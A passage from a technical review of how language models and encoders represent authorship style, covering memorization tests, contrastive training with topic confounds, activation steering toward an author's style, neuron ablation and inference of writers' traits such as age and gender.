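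Before any fine-tuning, Hicke and Mimno tested for memorization by asking both models who had written each sentence. Llama-3 named the right author 33% of the time and did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). Flan-T5 XL got one sentence right out of 8,181. Hicke and Mimno infer that Llama-3 partly relies on memorized text, while Flan-T5 builds a representation of each author's style during fine-tuning.

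Their counts partly support this. After fine-tuning, Llama-3 correctly attributed 80% of the sentences it had already recognised and 52% of the others. Earlier recognition clearly helped, but more than half of the correct answers were for sentences the model could not attribute before. Its accuracy rose from 1.3% to 62% for Marie Corelli, a popular Victorian novelist who is now little read, but fell from 88% to 44% for Charles Dickens, so fine-tuning seems to have overwritten some of what the model knew.

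The 33% may not all come from memory of the text. Hicke and Mimno assume that an untrained Llama-3 has no stylistic profile of most of these authors, which is less safe for Dickens than for Corelli. A model trained on a summary of *Oliver Twist*, but not on the novel, could also link a sentence that mentions Mrs Sowerberry to Dickens.

### Which features matter

Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences without retraining the classifiers. On the withheld novels, hiding proper nouns lowered accuracy by about 9% for Llama-3 and 4% for Flan-T5 XL. Flan-T5 probably lost little because most of the names in a withheld novel would have been new to it. We would expect a larger loss for Llama-3 if it identifies some books by their characters. Removing capital letters and punctuation lowered accuracy slightly for authors but hardly at all in a parallel test on genres, so the way these are used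 seems to be particular to individual writers.

Shuffling the words and hiding the stop words (common words such as "the", "of" and "she") hurt performance the most. After shuffling, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a classifier that only counts words. This is compatible with the 97% that probes scored on fully scrambled Eliot and Woolf, because the classifiers and probes were trained on different text. Sarfati and colleagues trained new probes on scrambled text, and their result shows that vocabulary is sufficient to tell the two novelists apart. Hicke and Mimno gave scrambled text to classifiers that had only seen normal sentences. The drop in performance shows that those classifiers depended on word order, though some of it may come from the input being unfamiliar.

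Studies of authorship have traditionally focused on common grammatical words because these depend little on a text's subject. Hicke and Mimno tested whether such words are special by comparing the effect of hiding them with that of hiding the same number of randomly chosen words. Hiding the random words reduced accuracy more, by about another 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL, so rarer words were at least as useful. Among the common words, pronouns mattered most to Flan-T5. Pronouns reflect a writer's choices to some extent, but also depend on whether a book has a first-person narrator or a heroine.

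Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, removed the problem of memory by training small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the books of one of eight authors, including Austen, Melville and Twain. They tested each model on a book by its own author that was left out of its training, and on books by the other seven. They repeated this ten times with different random samples. In every run, the model trained on an author's other books predicted the left-out book best. Knowing the author therefore helps to predict the next word, as the theory requires, although some of the help could come from an author's favourite subjects.

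To see where the advantage came from, they retrained the models on altered text. The models reliably learned the patterns of six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words alone, and three from text with every word replaced by its part of speech.

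## Separating an author's style from the topic

A writer's favourite subjects can identify the writer even without evidence from style. The author-topic model, which dates from 2004, represents authors by their subjects alone. It extends latent Dirichlet allocation by giving a topic mixture to each author instead of each document. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) treats each word of a paper as generated by randomly choosing one of the paper's co-authors, then a topic from that author's mixture, then a word from that topic.

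They fitted the model to papers by 2,037 authors from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. For each of 102 single-author papers that the model had not seen, they ranked all 2,037 authors by how well the model predicted the paper's words when given that author as the writer. With 400 topics, the true author's average rank was within the top 20. They had removed very common words beforehand, so function words contributed little to this result.

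Knowing the author helped most when the model had seen only a few words of a paper. With more words available, ordinary latent Dirichlet allocation predicted the rest of the paper better, because the paper's own words indicated its subject more precisely than the author's earlier work did.

Differences in topic can be mistaken for differences in style. Suppose a text is equally likely to be by author A or author B. A writes on topic 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they write on topic 2. The best guess from the topic is A for topic 1 and B for topic 2, which is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, even if both write in exactly the same style. Given 16 texts by the same author, each on an independently chosen topic, the best rule is to name A if at least nine are on topic 1 and B otherwise, which is right about 98% of the time. If both authors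 write only on topic 1, knowing the topic does not help identify the author.

### Training an encoder on pairs of texts

Most current authorship systems use an encoder, a transformer such as BERT that reads a whole passage and produces a hidden state for each token but does not write text. Developers take an encoder trained on general text and fine-tune it on texts labeled by author, often only with a username. The language models in earlier sections were trained without such labels.

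Each training example has an anchor text a, a positive text p by the same author, and one or more negative texts n by other authors. The network computes a similarity score s for each pair, and a contrastive loss rewards it for scoring the positive above the negatives. A common version is

loss = −ln [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / (exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(a, n)/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Suppose that τ is 0.5, the positive scores 0.6 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. The three exponentials are 3.32, 2.72 and 1.22, so the loss is −ln(3.32/7.26), or 0.78. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its exponential, so the first negative gets more than twice the push of the second. If that negative is similar because it shares the anchor's subject, the network has to find something other than the subject to tell the authors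 apart.

### Same author or same topic?

The choice of negatives therefore matters a great deal. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested its effect on comments from 100 subreddits, Reddit's topical communities. They built three training sets with the same anchors and positives, drawing the negatives from the anchor's conversation, from its subreddit, or from anywhere. They trained a separate RoBERTa encoder on each set of 210,000 examples, using a simpler contrastive loss with one negative at a time.

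When negatives could come from any subreddit, 55% of positives in the test set came from the anchor's subreddit, compared with 2% of negatives. A rule that chose the text from the anchor's subreddit, and guessed when both texts or neither came from it, would be right about 77% of the time (0.5 + (0.55 − 0.02)/2). The network trained on such examples also scored 77%.

| Negatives in training | Test: same conversation | Test: same subreddit | Test: anywhere |
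| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No authorship training | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| Anywhere | 59% | 65% | 77% |
| Same subreddit | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Same conversation | 68% | 69% | 70% |

The network with the highest score in the table did worst of the three trained networks when the wrong answer came from the same conversation. The network trained with wrong answers from the same conversation scored about the same on every test, which suggests that it relied least on topic.

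Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether networks match sentences by style or by content. For example, given an informal sentence, the network had to choose an informal sentence about something else over a formal paraphrase of the original. RoBERTa without authorship training did so only 5% of the time. Training raised this to 24% with negative examples from anywhere, 32% with negatives from the same subreddit and 42% with negatives from the same conversation. Even the best network therefore matched sentences by meaning more often than by style. It succeeded mostly on formality, scoring 69%, compared with 4% on contractions such as "didn't".

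The model learned some typographical habits. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted its vectors into seven clusters, 90% of the comments in one cluster used curly apostrophes, compared with an average of 0% in the others, and 97% of the comments in another cluster lacked final punctuation. Curly apostrophes persist when the subject changes, but they may reflect the writer's phone or software more than their style. Drawing the different-author examples from the same conversation also leaves some content clues. If one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors.

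### Removing the content, then the style

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question by altering the texts. It studies UAR (Universal Authorship Representation), an encoder that reads 16 comments, reviews or story paragraphs by a single author at once. As the example with two authors shows, the topics of 16 texts can alone reveal a great deal about who wrote them.

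In the first experiment, the researchers hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training text, about 44% of the tokens, and tested the resulting networks on unaltered text. Performance changed surprisingly little and sometimes rose. Networks trained on fan fiction improved on all three kinds of test text when the researchers hid only proper nouns, so character names had apparently been hurting performance. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise authors with much of the content missing, but not that a network trained on ordinary text ignores content.

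The second experiment tested that more directly. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the query texts, which should change the style but preserve most of the meaning. They then searched for other texts by the same author and scored each search by the reciprocal of the first correct result's rank, so a rank of four scored 0.25. For comparison, they used SBERT, an encoder trained to match texts by meaning.

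| Texts | UAR, original | UAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit comments | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Paraphrasing removed about 90% of UAR's score on comments and reviews, compared with 40% of SBERT's score on comments and 58% on reviews. UAR did worse than SBERT on the paraphrased reviews, so UAR used little of the content that SBERT could still match. UAR kept more of its score on fan fiction, perhaps because paraphrasing leaves names unchanged.

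Wang and colleagues also compared versions of UAR trained on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million Reddit users. When the queries were paraphrased, the versions that were better at finding authors lost more in absolute terms, and the team suggests that greater sensitivity to style explains part of their improvement. But all three versions lost about 90% of their original score, so the better ones do not seem to rely more on style.

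A later benchmark, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), compares 40 models, including UAR and the network trained on same-conversation negatives, on 96 datasets. Developers of those two models helped create it. One group of tests measures how well a model can tell whether two passages have the same author. It has three levels, from easy pairs where topic helps to hard pairs where it doesn't. The scores are AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

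| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAR (one of two versions tested) | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' network | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 |

UAR does better than the other network on the easy pairs but worse on the hard ones. Much of its advantage therefore came from topic, although the paraphrasing experiment shows that UAR also depends heavily on wording. Both networks are far from reliable on the hard pairs. When tests included a misleading text on the same subject, the best models chose by style only about 45% of the time.

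### Comparing averages and comparing tokens

Scientific papers allow a different kind of control, because researchers often publish several papers in one field. *HALvest-Contrastive* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset in which the anchor and positive come from different papers by exactly the same set of authors, and the negative comes from a paper in the same field by other people. About half of the examples have a single author, and the rest have several.

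A word-matching search method chose the right four-sentence passage 79% of the time when that passage could come from the same paper as the anchor, but failed when the passage had to come from a different paper. This is good evidence that the dataset removes the most obvious topical clues. But fields are broad, and a chemist's second paper is probably closer in topic to their first than a random chemistry paper is.

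The study described in the first section used this dataset to compare ways of scoring a pair of passages, starting each time from the encoder ModernBERT. One model averaged each passage's hidden states and took the cosine similarity of the two averages. Another compared individual tokens:

s(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, kⱼ),

where hᵢ is the state at token i of the anchor and kⱼ is the state at token j of the other passage. Each anchor token finds its best match, and the score adds up these similarities.

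Averaging can erase differences that token comparison preserves. Suppose the anchor has two tokens with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). One candidate has the same two states, and the other has (0.71, 0.71) twice. All three averages point the same way, so both candidates have a cosine similarity of 1 with the anchor. Token comparison gives the first candidate a score of 2 and the second a score of about 1.41.

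The two models from the first section had top-20 rates of 0.121 with averaging and 0.485 with token comparison. E5, an off-the-shelf encoder with no authorship training, reached 0.167 with averaging. So with averaging, the model fine-tuned for authorship did worse than E5 in the top 20, although it did slightly better in the top 100.

### Information that is available but not used

One possible explanation is that token comparison taught the encoder more about style. Kulumba and colleagues tested this by training linear probes at every layer to predict measurable writing habits from the average hidden state. The table gives each probe's best R², the share of the variation between passages it predicted.

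| Habit | Averaging | Token comparison | E5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average word length | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| Frequency of "we" | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Frequency of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Frequency of full stops | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.479 |

The near-identical scores suggest that general training on text had made these habits available and that fine-tuning had added little.

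A similarity score can still fail to reflect information that a probe easily recovers. Suppose that the first number of a vector represents topic and the second represents style, and the anchor text is (3, 1). A text by the same author on the opposite topic is (−3, 1), and a text by another author on the anchor's topic is (3, −1). A probe that uses the second number identifies the author every time. Cosine similarity to the anchor is −0.8 for the same author's text and 0.8 for the other author's, because the topic numbers are larger and dominate the score.

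The probes use averaged hidden states, so they would not detect anything that the token-comparing model stores in individual tokens and that averaging cancels out. Kulumba and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the habits they measured and do not claim that the models' hidden states are equivalent.

They patched hidden states from the right passage into a run on the wrong one, one layer at a time, to find where the models use information about authorship. At each layer, they measured how often the model ranked the right passage first, where guessing would give 50%. They defined the signal as consolidated at the earliest layer where this share passed 75%, which was layer 10 for the averaging model and layer 16 for the token-comparing model. A third model, which averaged pairs of neighbouring tokens before comparing them, passed 75% at layer 15 and had a top-20 rate of 0.497.

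It isn't clear exactly what these patches replaced. If a patch replaced the entire state at every position, the later layers would compute the same thing as they do for the right passage, and recovery would be complete at any layer. Yet recovery in the token-comparing model was only about 30% to 40% at layers 3 to 12. The passages differed in length by at most five tokens, which seems too little to explain the shortfall. The layer numbers are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, but the contrast between the models is more reliable because all of them went through the same procedure.

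### Why the scoring method might matter

Kulumba and colleagues explain the contrast through the gradient, which determines how training changes each hidden state to reduce the loss. When a 130-token passage is averaged, each state contributes 1/130 of the result, so every token gets the same signal, whether it is a comma or a technical term. The encoder must gather the relevant information before the final comparison so that the average of all the states points toward the author. With token comparison, each match has its own signal, and the encoder can keep refining individual tokens in its upper layers.

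They describe the signal under token comparison as sparse, with most tokens receiving none. By the formula above, this is true only of the passage being matched against, because every token in the anchor has a best match and so receives a signal. The method's distinguishing feature is that its signals are specific to individual tokens.

The argument explains why an averaging model has to gather information, but not why it should do so by layer 10 instead of just before the end. Snapshots from training give a partial answer. At first, patching the averaging model worked only in the uppermost layers. The turning point moved down to layer 15 after 3,000 steps, layer 13 after 10,000 and layer 9 by the end of training. In the token-comparing model, patches at layers 5 to 10 briefly worked after 1,500 steps, perhaps because the model was matching identical words, and the effect later moved to higher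 layers.

The patching experiments drew on only 148 test triplets, each with an anchor, a right passage and a wrong one, and kept only those that a model had ranked correctly before patching. In 50 of the triplets, the wrong passage shared at least one author with the anchor, which left 28 to 33 usable cases per model. All the fine-tuned models used ModernBERT as their backbone, so the layers could differ in another encoder.

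The study's most demanding topic control used another 48 triplets, in which the passage by the anchor's author came from a different field and the passage by another author came from the anchor's own field. The token-comparing model still ranked 46 correctly, and the averaging model 42. Field-specific vocabulary would have favoured the other author's passage, so these models had learned something about the authors that carries over between subjects.

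The probes show that word length and punctuation can be read from the model, and the patches show that some information in the full hidden state affects the score. That information has not been identified. Nobody removed word length or punctuation alone to see whether the ranking changed. As with the tense probes in the first section, information can be easy to read from a model but have little effect on what the model does.

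### Reading style from every layer

If different kinds of information matter at different depths, a system that reads only the last layer may miss some of it. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) modified UAR to produce one vector from its word vectors and one from each of its six layers. They trained each vector with its own contrastive loss and combined the seven similarity scores.

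The change helped whenever the test texts came from a different source than the training texts. For a model trained on fan fiction and tested on Amazon reviews, the share of searches with the right author in the top eight rose from 37.1% to 56.7%. Results were mixed when both came from the same source. For a model trained and tested on fan fiction, the share fell from 55.4% to 51.8%.

Removing layers one at a time suggested why. For the fan-fiction model, the word vectors and first three layers helped on Reddit and Amazon but hurt on fan fiction, while the last three layers helped on fan fiction. The later layers seem to have learned more that was specific to the training source, possibly including its subjects as well as its conventions. This may also explain why Kulumba and colleagues gained almost nothing from blending layers in their averaging model, since they trained and tested it on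 the same kind of text. They also merged the layers into one vector before comparing passages, whereas *Layered Insights* scores each layer separately.

### Describing style in words

Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2025) tried to describe in words what these vectors represent. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, they grouped authors whose vectors were close together and used language models to describe the style each group shared. With these explanations, people's performance on a difficult authorship task improved by 20% on average.

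In *IXAM*, Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into an interactive tool and applied it to Wegmann and colleagues' network. In a trial with three people, users agreed more about which features mattered with the tool than with fixed descriptions (38% overlap instead of 3%), but they were no better overall at telling whether the network was right. The developers warn that an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the network reached its decision, and suggest editing the text to see whether the prediction changes.

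Such a description is hard to check when nobody knows the correct one. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) avoided this problem by starting with known descriptions. They compiled 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use humor to engage", and had language models follow combinations of them to write 1.8 million answers to questions. They then trained a decoder to recover the instructions from each answer's style vector.

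The decoder's descriptions matched the original instructions better than those of a language model that read the answer. The language model's descriptions were a worse match than instructions drawn at random from the dataset, even when it was told what format to use. The comparison favours the decoder, which had learned the dataset's phrasing. But the decoder never saw the answer, so its success is good evidence that the vectors contain detailed information about style. This test did not examine whether an authorship system uses each of those details.

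### Authors with more than one style

Most of these methods also assume that an author's texts should lie close together. But someone who writes long, formal emails and short, unpunctuated comments may have an average style that resembles neither. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore represented each of 40,000 authors as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters in a space of style vectors, choosing the number of clusters that best predicted other texts by the same author. One cluster was enough for 21% of authors, 61% needed two to four, and 18% needed five or more. Mixtures identified authors substantially better than single clusters.

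The extra clusters could represent an author's different subjects. Yadav and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the improvement also appeared with two kinds of style vector designed to be insensitive to topic. However, one of these, StyleDistance, matched texts by style only 44% of the time when Rivera Soto and colleagues included a misleading text on the same subject, so its vectors still contain much information about content. A quarter of the data also consisted of paragraphs from individual novels, where a separate cluster might represent dialogue, a narrator or a recurring setting.

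## Steering a model toward one author's style

If a model's hidden states encode an author's habits, changing those states should change how the model writes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* by computing a vector for each user. For each text a user had written, such as a headline, they had GPT-3.5 write another from the same input. They ran both texts through Llama 2 7B and subtracted the hidden state for GPT-3.5's text from the one for the user's. The average of these differences is the user's vector, and it should mostly reflect style because both texts in each pair cover the same subject. One user liked colons and phrases such as "tips for". Steered with that user's vector, the model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents".

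A single vector mixes many habits and may also retain some of the user's favourite subjects, a problem *SteerX* (2025) raises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, built vectors from sparse autoencoder features instead. These lost less performance than ordinary vectors when the team changed the topics or lengths of the texts in a user's history. But when GPT-5 rated how well headlines matched the user, from 1 to 5, the new method averaged only 2.09 and the single-vector method 1.95.

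*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) uses a separate direction for each aspect of style. The model has to rewrite a text, such as a Reddit comment, in the style of another author's writing sample without changing the text's meaning.

### One direction per aspect

The aspects are tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features such as capitals and emojis. For each one, the model rewrites the sample with the opposite value, so that a funny passage becomes serious or a first-person passage moves into the third person. It makes four such rewrites, r₁ to r₄. The direction for aspect d is

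s_d = h(t) − [h(r₁) + h(r₂) + h(r₃) + h(r₄)] / 4,

where t is the sample and h is the hidden state at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of a text. After merging the aspect directions into one vector s, the researchers add it to the hidden states while the model reads the source text and writes the new version:

h′ = h + αs.

The steering acts on layers 8 to 18 of Llama 3.2 3B and layers 11 to 31 of Qwen3 4B. The number α sets its strength. A search chooses α separately for each text and rejects outputs that repeat themselves or fail to end. With a fixed α on Reddit development texts, the match with the target style peaked at 0.5, while similarity in meaning to the source fell from 0.87 at α = 0.4 to 0.30 at α = 0.9.

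The rewrites do not always isolate the intended aspect. According to GPT-4.1, vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of the structure rewrites. The figures for perspective and figurative language were 63.5% and 50.5%. Tran and colleagues chose these three less reliable aspects and tone for their main experiments because those four worked best in development.

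### What the directions share

For 15 target authors, Tran and colleagues compared the directions for every aspect except surface features. On average, every pair of directions pointed partly the same way. The researchers then removed the first principal component, which captures most of what the directions share. After that, 60% of pairs pointed partly in opposite directions, with perspective and structure opposing syntax and vocabulary. The directions kept 63% of their original length on average, ranging from 36% for tone to 83% for figurative language. Sentiment has a similar pattern, with a shared direction and tone-dependent residuals.

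Tran and colleagues call the common component an "authorship backbone", but the geometry alone is weak evidence for that interpretation. Every direction is computed from the same sample, so the directions would be similar whatever the sample contained. If h(t) and the averages for two sets of rewrites were three perpendicular vectors of equal length, the two directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing the common component also creates some conflict among the remainders, because they roughly cancel when added together. For example, six vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −0.2.

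The common component may also represent the difference between a person's writing and the model's, since the model wrote every rewrite, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that they could use the directions, especially those in the middle layers, to distinguish held-out text by the target author from text by another author, so the directions carry some information about the particular writer. Comparing the common component across authors would show how much of it is specific to each one.

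Steering gives better evidence that the remainders matter. The researchers fixed α at 0.5 and used Wegmann and colleagues' style network to measure the cosine similarity between the output and the sample.

| Vector added to Llama | Similarity to the sample's style |
| --- | --- |
| Common component | 0.267 |
| Common component with remainders reversed | 0.153 |
| Common component plus remainders | 0.339 |
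| Remainders alone | −0.166 |

Adding the remainders to the common component improved the score, and reversing them made it worse. Steering with the remainders alone barely changed the score from its unsteered value of about −0.20.

### Averaging and weighted merging

Suppose the directions for two aspects are (4, 3) and (4, −2), and the first number is the part they share. Their average is (4, 0.5), which keeps the shared part but loses most of the rest. Tran and colleagues instead use parameter competition balancing, a technique developed for merging trained models:

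s = Σ (R_d + A_d) s_d.

R_d has a separate value for each entry of the vector, namely that entry's share of the total absolute size at its position. A_d is the cosine similarity between direction d and the other directions combined. In the example, both directions have R = 1/2 at the first position. At the second, R is 3/5 for the first direction and 2/5 for the other. A is 10 / (5 × 4.47), or about 0.45, for both. The merged vector is therefore

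(0.95 × 4 + 0.95 × 4, 1.05 × 3 − 0.85 × 2) = (7.6, 1.45).

When scaled so that its first number matches the average's, the merged direction is (4, 0.76). It keeps about 50% more of the second number than the average does because the merge favours the larger of two conflicting values. If the directions were (4, 3) and (4, −3), the second number would cancel completely, as it does in an average. The full method also drops the entries it scores as less important, a step this example omits.

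On development texts, weighted merging scored 0.485, the figurative-language direction alone 0.463, and plain averaging 0.442. When measured with StyleDistance, another style encoder, figurative language alone did slightly better than the weighted merge, so the benefit of combining aspects is small and depends on the measure. All three methods scored far higher than a single direction made from neutral rewrites, which scored 0.055. Asking for rewrites in the opposite style to the sample, rather than neutral ones, may matter more than how the directions are merged.

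### Results on Reddit, Twitter and longer texts

The main tests paired texts with target authors, using 3,600 pairs from Reddit, 1,496 from Twitter and 100 with longer texts. Tran and colleagues scored style with three encoders: UAR, Wegmann and colleagues' network and StyleDistance. They rescaled each cosine similarity to (1 + cosine)/2, so 0.5 means no similarity. The table gives style scores from Wegmann and colleagues' network and meaning scores from SBERT. Where there are two figures, the first is for Llama and the second for Qwen.

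| Method | Reddit, style | Reddit, meaning | Twitter, style | Twitter, meaning | Long texts, style | Long texts, meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting with a description of the sample's register | 0.583, 0.533 | 0.635, 0.796 | 0.656, 0.431 | 0.689, 0.795 | 0.627, 0.612 | 0.783, 0.926 |
| Prompting with the aspects in words | 0.558, 0.478 | 0.597, 0.662 | 0.634, 0.415 | 0.678, 0.708 | 0.638, 0.601 | 0.784, 0.916 |
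| Steering with a single direction | 0.552, 0.655 | 0.712, 0.770 | 0.567, 0.737 | 0.704, 0.707 | 0.621, 0.701 | 0.551, 0.836 |
| TinyStyler, a trained system | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Steering with four aspects | 0.676, 0.678 | 0.681, 0.821 | 0.763, 0.756 | 0.551, 0.748 | 0.640, 0.715 | 0.788, 0.863 |

Steering with four aspects matched the target style better than these prompting methods or steering with the single direction. With Qwen, its lead over the single direction was only 0.014 to 0.023. Excluding a simpler prompt that led the models to copy, Qwen with four aspects also had the highest UAR scores, but only by 0.001 to 0.009. On long texts, prompting Qwen preserved meaning better than steering it did.

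TinyStyler's higher style scores on Reddit and Twitter are hard to interpret. It generates text from the same type of embeddings that Wegmann and colleagues' network produces, which may favour it on this measure. Its outputs were also 4.4 times as long as the source texts on Reddit and 2.3 times on Twitter, giving the encoder more text to match.

Tran and colleagues therefore asked people to compare Qwen's steered Reddit texts with TinyStyler's. Of the 210 judgments, three for each of 70 pairs, 114 favoured steering, 71 favoured TinyStyler and 25 were ties, so steering won 61.6% of the non-tied judgments. This win is meaningful because TinyStyler was trained on part of this Reddit dataset. But the researchers chose the shortest examples to limit the reading, and the participants did not compare steering with prompting or with a single direction. Steering won 71.2% of GPT-4.1's non-tied judgments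 on Reddit, 80.8% on Twitter and 93.9% on long texts. On the long texts, TinyStyler's outputs were only about a third as long as the sources.

### Copying the sample

On the Reddit data, Llama and Qwen got their highest style scores, 0.833 and 0.737, when a prompt told them to imitate the sample, which they did largely by copying it. Their overlap with the sample on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, was 0.591 for Llama and 0.411 for Qwen. With four-aspect steering, the overlap was 0.039 for Llama and 0.044 for Qwen.

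Larger models can fool an encoder in the same way. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three reviews by one of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its UAR vector was close enough to those of the real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and the other four 0% to 1.5%. But under each of two prompts, one of which forbade copying, Gemini's reviews contained about 700 sentences copied exactly from the samples. The reviewers' own texts shared 58 such sentences. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how well prompted models imitate everyday writers.

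### Control over style or knowledge of an author

The steered text overlaps little with the sample, so copying can't explain the steering results, but the model might still be picking up a broad style rather than an individual one. In one published example, a comment says Rooney is not for sale because his manager still thinks he can play an important part. The steered version omits the manager's opinion and ends "no u r soooo wrong lol". Another steered version changes "untouchable" to "UNTACHOOL". The samples are informal, but they contain no misspellings like this, so the vector seems to have pushed the model toward careless online writing in general.

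A control experiment supports this reading. Tran and colleagues expected their method to have less of an advantage when the only task was to change a text's formality. But when Llama made formal text informal, four-aspect steering scored 0.772 and the single direction 0.457, a bigger gap than on any of the authorship tests. When it made informal text formal, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.568 and 0.563. With Llama, the method also had a large advantage on Reddit and Twitter, where much of the writing is informal, and almost none on the longer texts. Wegmann and colleagues' network also detects formality better than finer habits of style.

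Steering can also succeed without the model having stored anything about the author beforehand. The researchers compute new directions from each sample, and the rewrites depend on the model's general ability to reverse a tone or a point of view. The results therefore show that changing hidden states can control several features of style, but not that the model has a representation of this particular person that it uses when nobody intervenes.

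Fine-tuning can produce a more convincing imitation, but it changes the model itself. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by writers from leading creative-writing programmes. When the AI had only a prompt, readers with the same training strongly preferred the human imitations, with an odds ratio of 0.16 for closeness to the author's style, where 1 means no preference. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's complete works raised the odds ratio to 8.16, and these readers then chose the AI's version about 74% of the time. Because the model learned much of the style from those books, the result does not show how well it represented the author before fine-tuning.

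### Removing individual neurons

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for literary style in single neurons instead. Enkhbayar ran Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and a GPT-4 imitation of it through GPT-2 Medium, then compared the average activations of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers. Of these, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly between the two texts, which is too many to identify a small set for Melville's style. The differences could equally reflect the texts' subject matter or the contrast between a person's writing and a model's.

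Silencing the neurons that differed most did not reliably make the output less literary. In one layer, silencing one neuron lowered a style score by 13.4% and silencing five lowered it by 8.0%, but silencing 50 raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Silencing neurons in two to four layers at once lowered the score by between 1.8% and 20.7%, with no steady trend. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

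The score is too crude to support that conclusion. It combines only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, and the outputs came from just three prompts. Amplifying the neurons that favoured Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas, so opposite interventions both appeared to improve the style. One published continuation from the unaltered model closely follows Melville's actual next sentence, so a change that raised the score could have made the text less like Melville's.

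In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) searched Llama 3 8B for neurons specific to one of two styles, excluding those strongly active for both. Silencing the neurons specific to Shakespeare's lines raised the share of successful translations into modern English from 63.8% to 68.4%. In separate tests, silencing neurons for the target style made informal text less likely to become formal and impolite text less likely to become polite. Silencing either source-style or target-style neurons also made the output less fluent. The Shakespeare result is at most weak evidence of neurons for an individual author, because his English differs from modern English in period as well as personal style.

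## What a model can tell about an unknown writer

The steering experiments started from samples of the target author's writing, but people usually give a model text without saying who wrote it. Researchers have tested whether a model can then infer the writer's traits, name the writer, or recognise the text as its own. A model can use what it has learned about teenagers in general to guess that a writer is a teenager. It can name the writer only if its training linked that name to similar writing. To recognise its own text, it must have learned what its own writing is like.

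### Traits such as age and education

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 could infer people's traits from essays they wrote for their OKCupid dating profiles in 2012. The model was given about 300 words per person and chose from a fixed set of labels, such as "male" and "female". The table compares its accuracy with that of a baseline that used only how common each label was.

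| Trait | Baseline | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% |

The low score on sexuality means the model chose the rarer labels far too often. The other scores are well above the baseline, but dating profiles describe their writers' jobs and hobbies, which can reveal a trait regardless of style. In one comparison, leaving out profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. A stricter test used student essays on set topics, too recent to be in the training data. Accuracy on gender was still 80%, so much of the signal must have come from how the students wrote or what they chose to say about the topic.

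In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had run a similar test on Reddit posts, comparing the models' guesses with what human investigators could find out about the writers. Larger models were consistently better at inferring traits.

Unlike those two experiments, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined hidden states, as *Language Models Model Us* recounts. The team had a language model play users of a given age, gender, education and social class, then trained linear probes on a chat model's hidden states to recover these traits. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. GPT-4 identified the invented users' intended age 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe. The probe may have found cues that GPT-4 missed, or it may have learned how a language model tends to caricature teenagers.

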